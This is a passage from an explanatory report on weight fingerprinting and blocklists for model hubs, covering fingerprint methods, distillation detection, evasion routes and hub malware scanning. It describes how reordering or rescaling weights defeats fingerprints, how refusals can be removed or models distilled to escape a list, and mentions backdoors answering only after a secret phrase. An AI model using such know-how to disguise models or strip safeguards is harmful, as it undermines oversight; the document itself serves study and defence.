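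Another problem is that a model only responds to requests, and the same weights may help one user to fix a security flaw and another to exploit it. Emulators and behaviour monitoring work on malware because it has to act harmfully when it runs, without any request from the victim. Some weight file formats can carry malicious code, which hubs scan for, but this is separate from what the model can do.

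Cohen discussed the similar case of a compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program. Under Cohen's definition, a compiler counts as a virus when someone uses it to compile a new version of itself. Because its behavior depends on the input, watching it run on other inputs doesn't show whether it can act as a virus.

Cohen's proof does not rule out exhaustive testing of a model, because a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word or part of a word it produces. In principle, testers could try every possible prompt up to a given length, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 pieces. Testers can instead ask a few hundred dangerous questions, which is enough to expose a model that answers them openly. Those questions may not expose a model whose maker trained it to answer only after a secret phrase, much as some viruses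 spread only on certain days.

False positives would also matter more for model weights than for viruses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate use for a file that closely resembles a virus, so wrongly flagging one does little harm, but many people use harmless models related to a dangerous one.

Antivirus companies also get help from their users, who install the software because they don't want malware and whose computers send back information about new files. Someone who downloads a refusal-removed model usually wants it, and would have no reason to install a program that detects it. A hub therefore has to judge a file by its contents, its description and any tests the hub has the resources to run. It also could not treat every unfamiliar file as suspect, because most model files are not copies of others.

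A list of weights has one advantage over a list of malware, because almost any programmer can write new malware but very few organisations can train a highly capable model from scratch. Most altered models therefore descend from a fairly small number of releases. Emulation worked against polymorphic viruses because it exposed the code that stayed the same, and a fine-tuned model may similarly be recognisable because its weights stay numerically close to its parent's.

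## Can a changed model be recognised by the similarity of its weights?

To measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model's weights, researchers treat the weights as one long list of numbers, which defines an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight. The arrow's length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The cosine of the angle between two models' arrows is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the models are unrelated.

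Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight base models with their developers' instruction-following versions. None of the 291 tables in Llama 3.1 8B was byte-identical in the two versions, but the cosine similarity was above 0.99 for all eight pairs. The change ranged from 0.6% of the base model's length, for Mistral 7B v0.3, to 15.6%, for Llama 3.2 1B. Prolonged further training changes a model much more. Versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had trained this way on code or mathematics had cosines of only 0.53 to 0.75 with their bases, still far above the level for unrelated models.

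### Making and comparing fingerprints

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, samples a model's weights without downloading the whole model. It reads the headers of the safetensors files to locate the tables of weights, then fetches 32 runs of 16,384 consecutive weights from each table, or one weight in 32 for a table of 4,096 by 4,096. The table's role in the model, its layer and its size determine where the runs start, so the tool samples any two models of the same shape at the same positions. For a GGUF file, it converts the quantized weights back to ordinary numbers and reverses the reordering of rows that the usual converter introduces. For a 7-billion-weight model, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes.

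The fingerprint contains four kinds of measurement:

- Sampled weights, which the tool compares by cosine.
- Spread curves. For each type of table, the tool calculates how widely the weights vary (their standard deviation) in the first layer, the second layer and so on, then checks whether the two models' curves rise and fall together.
- Norm vectors, which are short lists of scaling factors that a model applies between its larger calculations. The tool reads these in full.
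- Singular values. A table of weights turns one list of numbers into another and stretches some inputs more than others. Its singular values are the amounts of stretching, from the largest down.

A formula combines these measurements into a probability that one model descends from the other. If the tool cannot take one, it substitutes the average for unrelated models, so that the gap does not count as evidence of a match. It reports a parent only at a probability of 0.90 or more and labels anything between 0.50 and 0.90 suggestive. The fingerprints of 37 well-known base models take up 57 megabytes, or about 1.5 megabytes each.

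In one test, a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with its parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. Bin Adil and Aamir then collected 15 models whose developers had documented the parent. They set aside two that their tool could not yet handle, one that its maker had expanded from 32 layers to 48 and one in a 4-bit format that the tool cannot unpack. For each of the other 13, the tool picked the right parent from eight candidates. It also made no false match among 107 pairs from different model families. The highest probability it gave any of those pairs was 0.66, and the lowest it gave a true pair was 0.94. The test was small, and a tool with a true false positive rate of 2 or 3% could plausibly make no errors in 107 pairs.

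Combining several signals matters because a single one can mislead. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that the spread curves of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B had a correlation of 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) later applied the same method to 27 pairs of models from different developers, and five scored above 0.927, so the Pangu score is weak evidence on its own.

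### Spectral fingerprints

Chen and colleagues compared more than 110 pairs of models using two fingerprints based on singular values. The coarser one, Trace, takes the square root of the sum of the squared singular values for each weight table, from the first layer to the last. It then correlates the resulting curves for the two models. Unrelated models scored 0.31 on average, and models of different sizes from the same series scored 0.65. Models with the same base always scored at least 0.997.

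Trace can therefore find a model's family but can't tell its members apart, because nearly all of them score about 1. Three older methods that Chen and colleagues tested had the same problem.

Their finer method, subspace alignment, finds the 256 directions in which each table stretches its input most. It then scores how well the two models' directions line up, counting only the worst-aligned ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.976 against a version fine-tuned on 5,200 examples and 0.889 against one fine-tuned on 52,000. The two versions that Alibaba developed from the Qwen3-4B base model scored only about 0.2 against it.

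Subspace alignment measures how much a model has changed, which is weak evidence of whether the change was harmful. Quantization also affects the score. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B, with no further training, scored 0.357 against the original, while the instruction-following version scored 0.823.

### Telling a harmful version from a harmless one

In choosing their 107 negative pairs, Bin Adil and Aamir left out wrong parents from the right family, such as a later release of the same base model, because those models are related. These are the hardest cases for a blocklist, because the hub must block a harmful model without blocking harmless ones made from the same base.

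In an invented example, a base model's arrow has length 100. One person fine-tunes the model for a harmful purpose and another for a harmless one. Each change has length 5, and the two are perpendicular to each other and to the base. A change of 5% is realistic, since Wang measured 4.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Bin Adil and Aamir report that changes from separate training runs are usually nearly perpendicular.

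The cosine is the sum of the position-by-position products of the two models' weights, divided by the product of the two models' lengths. The perpendicular parts contribute nothing to the sum, which leaves 100² = 10,000. Each model's squared length is 100² + 5² = 10,025, so the product of the two lengths is also 10,025. The cosine is 10,000 / 10,025, or about 0.9975.

If someone trains the harmful model a little more, adding another perpendicular change of length 2, the cosine between the harmful model and this altered copy is the square root of 10,025 / 10,029, or 0.9998. A hub would have to block a model whose cosine with the harmful one is 0.9998 and allow one whose cosine is 0.9975.

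Subtracting the base model's weights from all three models leaves only the changes. The harmful and harmless changes are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. The harmful change and its altered copy have a cosine similarity of 25 / (5 × √29), or 0.93.

| Compared with the harmful model | Cosine of all weights | Cosine after subtracting the base |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless fine-tuned model | 0.9975 | 0 |
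| Harmful model with a little more training | 0.9998 | 0.93 |
| Equal merge of the harmful and harmless models | 0.9994 | 0.71 |
| 4-bit copy of the harmful model | 0.9980 | 0.62 |
| 4-bit copy of the base | 0.9968 | 0 |

A very strict threshold on the cosine of all weights would work in this example but not in general. If the harmful and harmless changes each had length 1 instead of 5, the two models would have a cosine of 0.9999, higher than the altered copy's in the table. Many real changes are even smaller. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of model merging, reports a fine-tuning run that moved the weights by only 0.44% of their length.

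Some evidence suggests that subtracting the base model's weights also helps with real models. In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained software to predict, from an image classifier's weights, which kinds of picture the classifier had been trained on. Subtracting the base weights raised accuracy from 91.1% to 96.8% for one type of classifier but made no difference for another. For language models, *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that the main directions of the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base's weights encode the key abilities that fine-tuning added.

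#### The base has to be known

Subtraction only works if the hub has the right base model. If the uploader has not named it, the hub could usually identify it from a fingerprint of the whole model and then subtract its weights.

The right base to subtract is the closest common ancestor of the models being compared. Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals would normally start from the developer's instruction-following version, and so would many people with harmless aims. Suppose the change from the original base to this version is also of length 5 and perpendicular to both later changes. If the hub subtracts the original base, the harmful and harmless changes both include that shared step, and their cosine is 0.5 instead of 0.

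Shin and colleagues also found a substitute for a missing base model. They averaged many models that shared the base and adjusted this average during training, which gave slightly better accuracy than the true base. In the illustration, the average of 25 sibling models, each 5 units from the base in mutually perpendicular directions, would lie only 1 unit from it. Real siblings often share part of their training, so their average may lie further away.

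#### What quantization does

Quantization adds a rounding error to almost every weight. If a 4-bit copy has a cosine of 0.998 with its parent, and the errors are perpendicular to the parent's weights, the combined length of the errors is about 6.3% of the parent's length. In the illustration this is 6.3, which is longer than the harmful change. The cosine after subtraction therefore falls to 0.62, even though the copy behaves almost exactly like the listed model. If the harmful change had a length of 0.5, the cosine would be 0.08.

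With half a million sampled weights, a cosine of 0.08 would still stand out, because unrelated changes would typically have cosines within about 0.001 of zero. However, rounding errors can be related, because two models with almost the same weights round in almost the same way. If the list contained only a 4-bit version of the harmful model, a 4-bit copy of the harmless base could have a cosine of up to 0.78 with it after subtraction. The organisation running the list should therefore fingerprint the unquantised version whenever it can find one.

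Bin Adil and Aamir met the same difficulty in practice. At four bits or fewer, modelDNA cannot distinguish a quantized copy of a base model from a lightly fine-tuned one, so it labels the file as fine-tuned and adds a warning. It also made the opposite mistake, labelling a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B as a quantized copy. That version had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its parent. In both cases modelDNA still found the right parent.

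#### Matching a training run

A match after subtraction shows that two models share all or part of a training run, but the comparison is a poor test of whether they share an ability. *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026) examined a crystal-design model that was fine-tuned several times for the same goal, with different random starting conditions. The weight changes from two of these runs had a cosine similarity of only 0.21.

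Someone with the training data for a listed model could therefore repeat the fine-tuning and get a model that does the same thing but barely matches the listed one. This result comes from a crystal generator, and the figure may differ for language models. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, the weights from two runs of the same recipe differed by 0.47% of their length, about as much as one run had moved them. If both runs moved the weights equally far, the cosine similarity between their changes was about 0.4.

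### Merged models

Most merges are roughly weighted averages of their parents, so the value at each sampled position in a merged model is the same average of the parents' values. Bin Adil and Aamir use this to work out a merge's recipe from fingerprints alone. Fitting the proportions directly is unreliable, because parents with a common base are nearly identical and many different recipes fit almost equally well. They solve this by requiring the proportions to sum to 100%, which is equivalent to subtracting one candidate, ideally the base, from all the others and fitting the differences.

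NeuralPipe-7B merges two Mistral models in published proportions that vary from layer to layer. The proportions recovered for its attention tables had a correlation of 0.999 with the published ones. Monarch-7B combines three models in proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, and the method gave 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%.

However, modelDNA labelled Monarch-7B as ambiguous. It labels a model a merge only if a mixture of parent models removes at least 30% of the difference that remains after fitting the best single parent. Monarch-7B reached 22%, while a fine-tuned model that is not a merge reaches about 25% by chance. Lowering the threshold would detect more merges but would also mislabel ordinary fine-tuned models as merges.

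The method needs a list of possible parents, which a blocklist would partly supply. Someone would still have to test whether a merged model that is 30% derived from a listed model keeps the listed model's dangerous abilities.

### Fingerprints that require running the model

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, fingerprint a model by its internal response to harmful requests. They run the model on thousands of harmful and harmless prompts and record the numbers inside each layer at the end of every prompt. They average these numbers separately for the harmful and harmless prompts, subtract one average from the other, and combine the differences from the middle layers into a single list of numbers called the refusal direction. About 500 prompts give almost the same result as 10,000.

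One method for comparing model weights identified the correct family for all 76 altered models in its test, which came from six families. Quantized copies had cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99 with their parent models, fine-tuned models 0.68 to 0.93 and merges 0.67 to 0.79. Independently trained models scored within 0.03 of zero.

The method was much weaker on the models that matter most for a blocklist. Two versions of Llama 3 8B whose makers had broken their safety training scored only 0.47 and 0.50. These scores are still high enough to identify the family, and Xu and Sheng suggest that such a drop could indicate tampering. But a distilled model scored 0.57 against an ordinary 4-bit copy from the same family, and a pruned model, with many of its weights deleted, scored 0.30. A score of about 0.5 therefore doesn't show that anyone removed the refusals. The method also cannot tell which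 of many refusal-removed versions a hub has, and Xu and Sheng did not test it against someone trying to defeat it.

Other methods compare the internal numbers two models produce on the same prompts. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found that a common similarity measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), can be misleading. With 200 prompts, two sets of random numbers scored 0.976. Even after correcting this bias, unrelated language models scored 0.65 on average, probably because models trained on similar text learn similar things. One small Qwen3 model was closer to an unrelated Qwen2.5 model (0.685) than to its own instruction-following version (0.674).

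Tang and colleagues propose measuring how strongly each layer changes the numbers it receives and how far those numbers have moved from their starting point. In their tests, this separated related from unrelated models better than several existing methods. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (Wu, Zhao and Wang, 2025) measures how a model's tables respond to random disturbances, a method that sorted models into families with 94% accuracy. All these methods take more computation than reading a sample of the file, because the hub must load and run at least part of the model.

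### Why weights lack the protection that pictures have

An altered photograph has to look much like the original to be worth sharing, but very different sets of weights can give exactly the same answers.

The simplest example is reordering a layer's internal units, of which there may be thousands. Each unit processes the layer's input using its own row of weights and passes on the result using its own column in another table. The model then adds up the units' contributions. Because the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, anyone can shuffle the units as long as each unit's row and column move together. Almost every number ends up in a new position, but the model behaves as before, whereas shuffling the rows of pixels in a photograph would ruin it.

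Rescaling works because two changes to the weights can cancel out. At certain points in a model, one can double one set of weights and halve the corresponding weights in the next.

Rotation applies to pairs of tables that the model uses only to calculate how well two lists of numbers line up. Rotating both lists in the same way doesn't change the result, just as turning a clock doesn't change the angle between its hands.

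In *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed using these changes to mark copies of a model, so that a developer could trace a leak to the customer responsible. Each type of change took less than ten seconds on a 7-billion-weight model. They acknowledged a weakness in the scheme: someone who knows the method can scramble the model again without making it perform worse.

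When Wang shuffled the units in one layer of a Qwen2.5 model, the cosine similarity between that layer's weights and those of the corresponding layer in the model's instruction-following version fell from about 1 to 0.002, but the layer's outputs changed by less than 0.00001, because of rounding. Rescaling lowered the cosine similarity less, to between 0.94 and 0.97.

### Signals that survive scrambling

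Researchers have responded by looking for quantities that these changes do not affect. GhostSpec (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *Ghost in the Transformer*) multiplies pairs of tables together before computing singular values. Suppose *Q* and *K* are the tables for the "query" and "key" calculations, and someone rotates both by *R*. The product becomes (*QR*)(*KR*)ᵀ = *QRR*ᵀ*K*ᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping a table's rows and columns. For any rotation or reordering, *RR*ᵀ cancels out, so the product is still *QK*ᵀ.

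In tests on Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity of the raw weights fell to 0.39 after reordering and 0.60 after rescaling, while GhostSpec's main score stayed at 0.976, the same as for an ordinary fine-tuned model. GhostSpec also recognised models that had been cut down to a smaller size, for which the raw comparison gave 0. However, it gave one unrelated model, OPT-6.7B, a score of 0.50, so a hub would have to set its threshold carefully.

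The table collects the measurements from these studies. The scores are on different scales, so each is best compared with the score for unrelated models in the same row.

| Signal | Unrelated models | Ordinary fine-tuning | 4-bit quantization | Long further training | Reordering of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of raw weights | About 0 | Above 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.51–0.75 | 0.002–0.39 |
| Length of each table (Trace) | 0.03–0.62 | At least 0.997 | 1.000 | Not measured | No change, by arithmetic |
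| Singular values of products (GhostSpec) | 0–0.50 | 0.976 | Not measured | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| Refusal direction | About 0 | 0.68–0.93 | 0.97–0.99 | Not measured | Not measured |

The quantization figure for refusal directions may include copies at other precisions. Trace does not change when a table's numbers are reordered, because the sum of their squares stays the same, but rescaling can change that sum.

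Subtracting the base separates siblings better than any of these signals, but it stops working once someone has scrambled the units. A hub that has the original model could first try to undo the scrambling by looking for the order of units that best matches the original. Tang and colleagues describe an existing method that aligns two models' weights this way before comparing them, though they expect it to struggle after large changes to the weights.

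### Deliberate evasion

*SELF* (2025) and *FNF* (2026) also find that changing a model's weights without changing its function defeats methods that compare weights directly, and each proposes a method that resists such changes. The *FNF* method uses information about which groups of internal units are active together, and it still recognised related models after their weights were reordered and rescaled.

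These tests mostly use changes that the designers anticipated. Bin Adil and Aamir cite published attacks that defeated fingerprints researchers had thought robust, and they do not claim that modelDNA would withstand someone able to retrain a model extensively. Their tool is also public, so an uploader could check a disguised file against it before uploading, much as outsiders could experiment with Apple's NeuralHash. Keeping the tool private would make this harder, but it would also make it harder for users to challenge a hub's decision to block their models.

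If a model's raw weights match no known model's but its singular values closely match one's, someone has probably rearranged the weights. modelDNA reports this pattern as an anomaly. It doesn't prove bad intent, just as packing doesn't in software. The usual GGUF converter reorders some rows, and a developer might use Fernandez and colleagues' method to mark copies. A hub could reasonably send such files to a human reviewer, who could test what the model does.

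Fingerprints can recognise a model only if it inherited weights from a known one, so distillation, which copies none, leaves them nothing to match.

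## Can distillation or retraining carry a capability into a model that matches nothing?

In distillation, a developer trains one model, called the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has written. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The developer chooses a base model as the student and collects prompts, such as mathematics problems.
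2. They send each prompt to the teacher and save its answer, often with the reasoning that leads up to it.
3. They fine-tune the student on the pairs of prompts and answers, so that it learns to produce similar text.

Distillation doesn't require the teacher's weights, so anyone who can send prompts to the teacher can distill it, even if it runs only on a company's servers.

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length, and six smaller models distilled from it. Each smaller model began as a version of Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama, so a fingerprint of its weights would match Qwen or Llama. R1 has 671 billion weights and the smaller models have between 1.5 and 70 billion, in tables of different sizes, so nobody can compare them with R1 position by position. If R1 were on a blocklist, the smaller models would pass, because a hub could not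 block everything descended from Qwen and Llama.

A student model may also be built without using another developer's weights. According to Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, the developers of OLMo 2 fine-tuned it partly on responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had trained OLMo 2 from scratch, so comparing its weights with those of earlier models would find no match.

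### What the outputs reveal

If the weights show no match, a hub could compare what the models write. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives each model 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of France is", and records the 20 most likely next words or word pieces, read from near the model's last layer. To compare two models, it divides the number of entries on both lists by the number on at least one, then averages over the 250 sentences. Two lists of 20 that share 13 entries have 27 different entries between them, so they score 13/27, or 0.48.

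| Pair of models | Pairs compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 3 | 0.48 |
| Distilled model and its own base | 3 | 0.39 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 |

The models in the first row share no weights, yet they resemble each other more than a distilled model resembles the base model whose weights it inherited. Correcting for words that appear regardless of the prompt makes the two scores almost equal, at 0.35 and 0.33. A high score therefore doesn't show that one model came from another. Three pairs are too few to estimate either average precisely.

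Wu and colleagues also ranked 33 candidate models by their similarity to each of five R1 students. The student's documented base ranked first once and second four times. In those four cases, a close relative of the base ranked first, such as its instruction-following version. The comparison therefore roughly identified the model each student started from, but it could not have identified the teacher, because R1 was not among the candidates.

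In a separate test, the researchers compared 13 models with DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek had developed into R1. As a group, the R1 students agreed with V3 no more than several models unrelated to R1 did. Two R1 students gave V3's most common first word 85% of the time, compared with 86% for two ordinary Qwen3 models. One Llama-based student agreed with V3 more than a Llama model without R1's training (79% against 69%), so distillation probably left a trace, but it was too faint to identify the students. The researchers recommend using the method to narrow down candidates and warn against treating it as proof on its own.

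### Can any method name the teacher?

Two methods from 2026 can identify the teacher a student model was distilled from, if the investigator already has a list of possible teachers. Rawat and colleagues compare the student with an earlier version of itself. They collect text from each possible teacher and measure both versions' loss on it, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The most likely source is the teacher on whose text the loss fell most between the earlier version and the student.

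Suppose the earlier version has a loss of 1.3 on teacher A's text and 0.8 on teacher B's, and the student has losses of 0.9 and 0.7. The student predicts B's text better, but so did the earlier version. The loss fell by 0.4 on A's text and only 0.1 on B's, so the method identifies A as the teacher. Using the student's loss alone, the researchers named the right teacher for 2 of 19 students they had distilled themselves. Using the drop in loss, they were right for all 19, choosing among four candidates each time. They were also right for seven publicly released models distilled from R1, choosing among ten.

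The method depends on the teacher's full reasoning. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, they got none of the seven right. Companies that sell access to closed reasoning models often show users only a summary of the reasoning, which would hamper an investigator in the same way.

A hub would more often have to decide whether an upload was distilled from any listed model at all. When Rawat and colleagues set their threshold using other students of the same teacher, 93% of their judgements about the public models were correct. When the teacher was new to the detector, accuracy on their own student models was 60.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

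Jang and colleagues' method needs only the text that the models produce. It replaces each word with its part of speech, counts sequences of three to five of these tags, and looks for grammatical patterns that the student shares more with one teacher than with the others. They tested it on 12 models that various groups had made by further training R1's students. It identified R1 as the teacher of all 12, with both mathematical and conversational prompts, and correctly did not identify R1 for the two base models that had not been trained on its output. Rawat and colleagues' method also identified R1 for all 12 with mathematical prompts, but for none of them with one set of conversational prompts and only four with the other. An outsider could easily choose a comparison model that DeepSeek had already distilled, and in that case the method identified R1 for three or fewer.

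Both results rely heavily on students of R1, and Jang and colleagues concede that closely related teachers may be impossible to tell apart. They add that a model with no match may still have learned from a teacher at an earlier stage, which later training has hidden.

A teacher's developer could make distilled students easier to detect by building a watermark into the teacher, in the form of a statistical preference for certain words. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), students distilled from two watermarked teachers picked up the preference, and a detector flagged 79% and 81% of their texts, compared with about 1.4% for students of unmarked teachers. This helps only if the developer added the watermark before anyone began collecting the teacher's output, and Rawat and colleagues cite research showing that further training can often weaken or remove such marks.

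Proof that a model was distilled from a listed one would be less useful to a blocklist than to a company protecting its product. The student may have learned only arithmetic from the listed model, so the hub would still have to test what the student can do.

### Starting again from another model

Distillation can be cheap when the task is narrow. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small model to pull specific facts out of radiology reports. Having a larger model label 2,000 reports cost $4.88, and fine-tuning the small model on them took 1.65 hours of computing, which cost $1.17. The small model then did about as well as GPT-4o. All 20 experimental runs together cost $67 in computing. At the same rates, 200,000 examples would cost about $600. Distilling a broad skill such as hacking would cost more, because each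 example would be much longer and somebody would have to choose and check the examples.

Someone who has the training examples for a listed model can repeat the fine-tuning on a different base model without a teacher model, at a cost similar to the $1.17 above if the set is small. Even on the same base, a repeated fine-tune only partly matches the first, and on a different base the comparison doesn't work. To block this, the hub would also have to list the training data, but a data file is as easy to alter as a weight file.

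Removing a model's refusals again takes even less effort. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" by anyone who has the weights. If a hub blocks one refusal-removed version of a model, people can still make another from the lawful original.

Fingerprints might work better against this route than against the others. One common technique uses the model's refusal direction, which hardly changes when computed from more prompts. Two people who apply this technique to the same model would therefore probably change its weights in similar ways. A hub that subtracted the original model's weights from both versions might then recognise the second from the first. This would fail if the second person used a different technique or a different model.

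Some models need little alteration before they will help with dangerous tasks. AISI reported that safeguards barely hindered its cybersecurity tests of two leading open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or hazardous biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A hash list that covered only models with their refusals removed would not block GLM-5.2 itself.

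### Waiting for another developer

A person who can't get a listed model can also wait for another company to release one that is as good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap at release has ranged from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 175 for Ergo, with R1 at 130.

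In cybersecurity the gap is wider. *Open-weight models*, a collection by the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model. AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months that summer, shorter than the six to ten months it found for models released between January and September 2025.

The real gaps may be longer, because developers can prepare for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests and found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

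All of these figures measure how long a closed model's abilities take to reach the public. A blocklisted model would itself have open weights, so the relevant delay is how soon a second developer would release an equally capable one. Raschka's index gives a rough estimate, since it puts the leading Chinese and American open-weight models about three months apart. If hubs blocked the better one, the other country's developers might match it in about that time, provided they kept up their pace. Members could list the second model too, but they would then be banning a level of ability rather than a particular file.

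A shortage of money slows other developers less than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Zhipu, now called Z.ai, makes the strongest open-weight models in cybersecurity. Distillation may be part of the reason, and American companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models.

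The abilities also spread to cheaper machines. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before.

A delay of a few months still has some value. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using closed models that attackers can't run without safeguards. Epoch AI's tests suggest defenders have a lot to do. In October 2026, it reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

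### How many people would take the trouble?

Defenders of a list can reply that most people who download a model want it ready to use. Each way around a block requires more than a download.

| Route | What it requires | What a weight fingerprint would match |
|---|---|---|
| Distilling a listed model | The model or its saved answers, a base model and some skill | The student's base |
| Repeating a fine-tune on another base | The training examples and a little computing | The new base |
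| Removing refusals afresh | A lawful model and some skill | The lawful model, and perhaps the listed version |
| Using another developer's model | A wait of several months | Nothing on the list |

The skill required is an obstacle for some people. Rawat and colleagues are specialists, and 5 of the 24 student models they distilled did no better than their base models. Someone who only wants a chatbot that answers everything is unlikely to get as far as they did.

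How many people would try to rebuild a blocked model is a matter of opinion. The security commentator Adrian Sanabria, in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), gives a rule of thumb that attackers do no extra work unless forced to, and says long-known security flaws still serve ordinary criminals well enough. This supports the case for a list, but it also suggests that criminals who lost access to one model would switch to the easiest lawful one rather than try to rebuild it. Civitai's count of blocked uploads doesn't show how many uploaders then made a new version.

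The share of users who would remake a listed model may matter less than whether one of them publishes the result, because everyone else could then download it as easily as before. The list would restrict access until the new version was uploaded, and again once a hub identified that version. A hub could estimate the combined effect by counting downloads of similar models before and after it removed one, but no hub appears to have published such a count.

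## What do model hubs already scan for?

Hugging Face automatically scans uploads for malware and leaked passwords, so a blocklist check would join several that already run. None of the existing checks measures what a model can do.

### What happens to an uploaded file

When a user uploads a 4.4-gigabyte GGUF copy of a 7-billion-weight model, the hub hashes the file in chunks for storage and also keeps a SHA-256 hash of the whole file.

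According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, every commit (a saved change to a repository) triggers a scan with ClamAV, a free antivirus program. The scan can take a few minutes, after which the file gets a badge marking it as ok or infected. If any file in the repository is unsafe, the page displays a warning to visitors, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file. Cisco, which adapted ClamAV for AI model files, says it scans every public file on the hub.

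That coverage is doubtful for large files. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's documentation said in July 2026 that the hub scanned every file, but by 29 November limited the virus scan to files under 2 gigabytes. In the company's forum thread *ClamAV*, a user had already asked how the hub handled larger files when the program could not read them. A 2-gigabyte limit would exclude the 4.4-gigabyte file and typical files from larger models. The 15 original files of Qwen3.6-27B average about 3.6 gigabytes.

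In August 2026 Hugging Face listed four other scans in its security documentation:

- **Pickle scanning** lists the outside functions that a file in the pickle format, described below, would use when someone loads it.
- **Secrets scanning** looks for passwords and access keys that uploaders have included by mistake. If the scanner confirms that a key works, the hub emails the owner, according to Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights*.
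- **Protect AI's Guardian**, a commercial scanner, looks for malicious code in pickle files and in several other model formats.
- **JFrog's scanner**, also commercial, analyses any code it finds inside a model file to judge whether it is malicious.

The hub also looks files up on VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus products. *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, October 2025) explains that the hub compares each file's hash with VirusTotal's database and never sends the file itself. The hub shows a result only if VirusTotal has already analysed an identical file.

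Files that fail a scan can remain available for download. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository whose files, once loaded, ran commands, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download from it on the day of the report.

### The pickle problem

Pickle is a standard way to save data in the programming language Python. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes it as the default format for weights in PyTorch, a widely used program for building and training models.

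A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved data. For a table of weights, the instructions amount to importing a function that builds tables and calling it with the saved dimensions and numbers. But a pickle file can import almost any function, including one that runs commands on the computer, so a malicious file can attack as soon as someone loads the model.

A scanner can read the list of imports without running the file. An unexpected import is suspicious but doesn't prove that the file is malicious, because developers sometimes include code in model files for legitimate reasons. JFrog found that Hugging Face's other scanners had flagged a harmless test file whose name indicated that any detection would be a false positive. In 2025 JFrog said its own scanner eliminated 96% of the other scanners' false positives, but this is a vendor's figure for its own product. Scanners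 also miss malware. In February 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, reported finding malware in a model hosted on Hugging Face.

Safetensors solves most of the problem by leaving out instructions altogether, so loading a file does not call any function that the uploader chose.

Some models still need code that safetensors files can't hold. For example, a developer who invents a new kind of layer has to supply Python code that tells other people's software how to use the weights. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.7%. The code runs only if the user changes a setting to trust it, but many users think the setting just lets the software read a model's description. The researchers also describe safetensors adoption as low, though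 they studied repositories with custom code, which may not be typical.

### How well do the scanners work?

The largest published check of Hugging Face is *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). Düzgün, a security researcher, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026. Of the 226,310 that contained GGUF files, five were malicious, or about one in 45,000. Users had downloaded those five 2,428 times by the next day. The title's "victims" overstates the harm, because the hub counts downloads rather than people, and nobody knows how many computers the malware infected.

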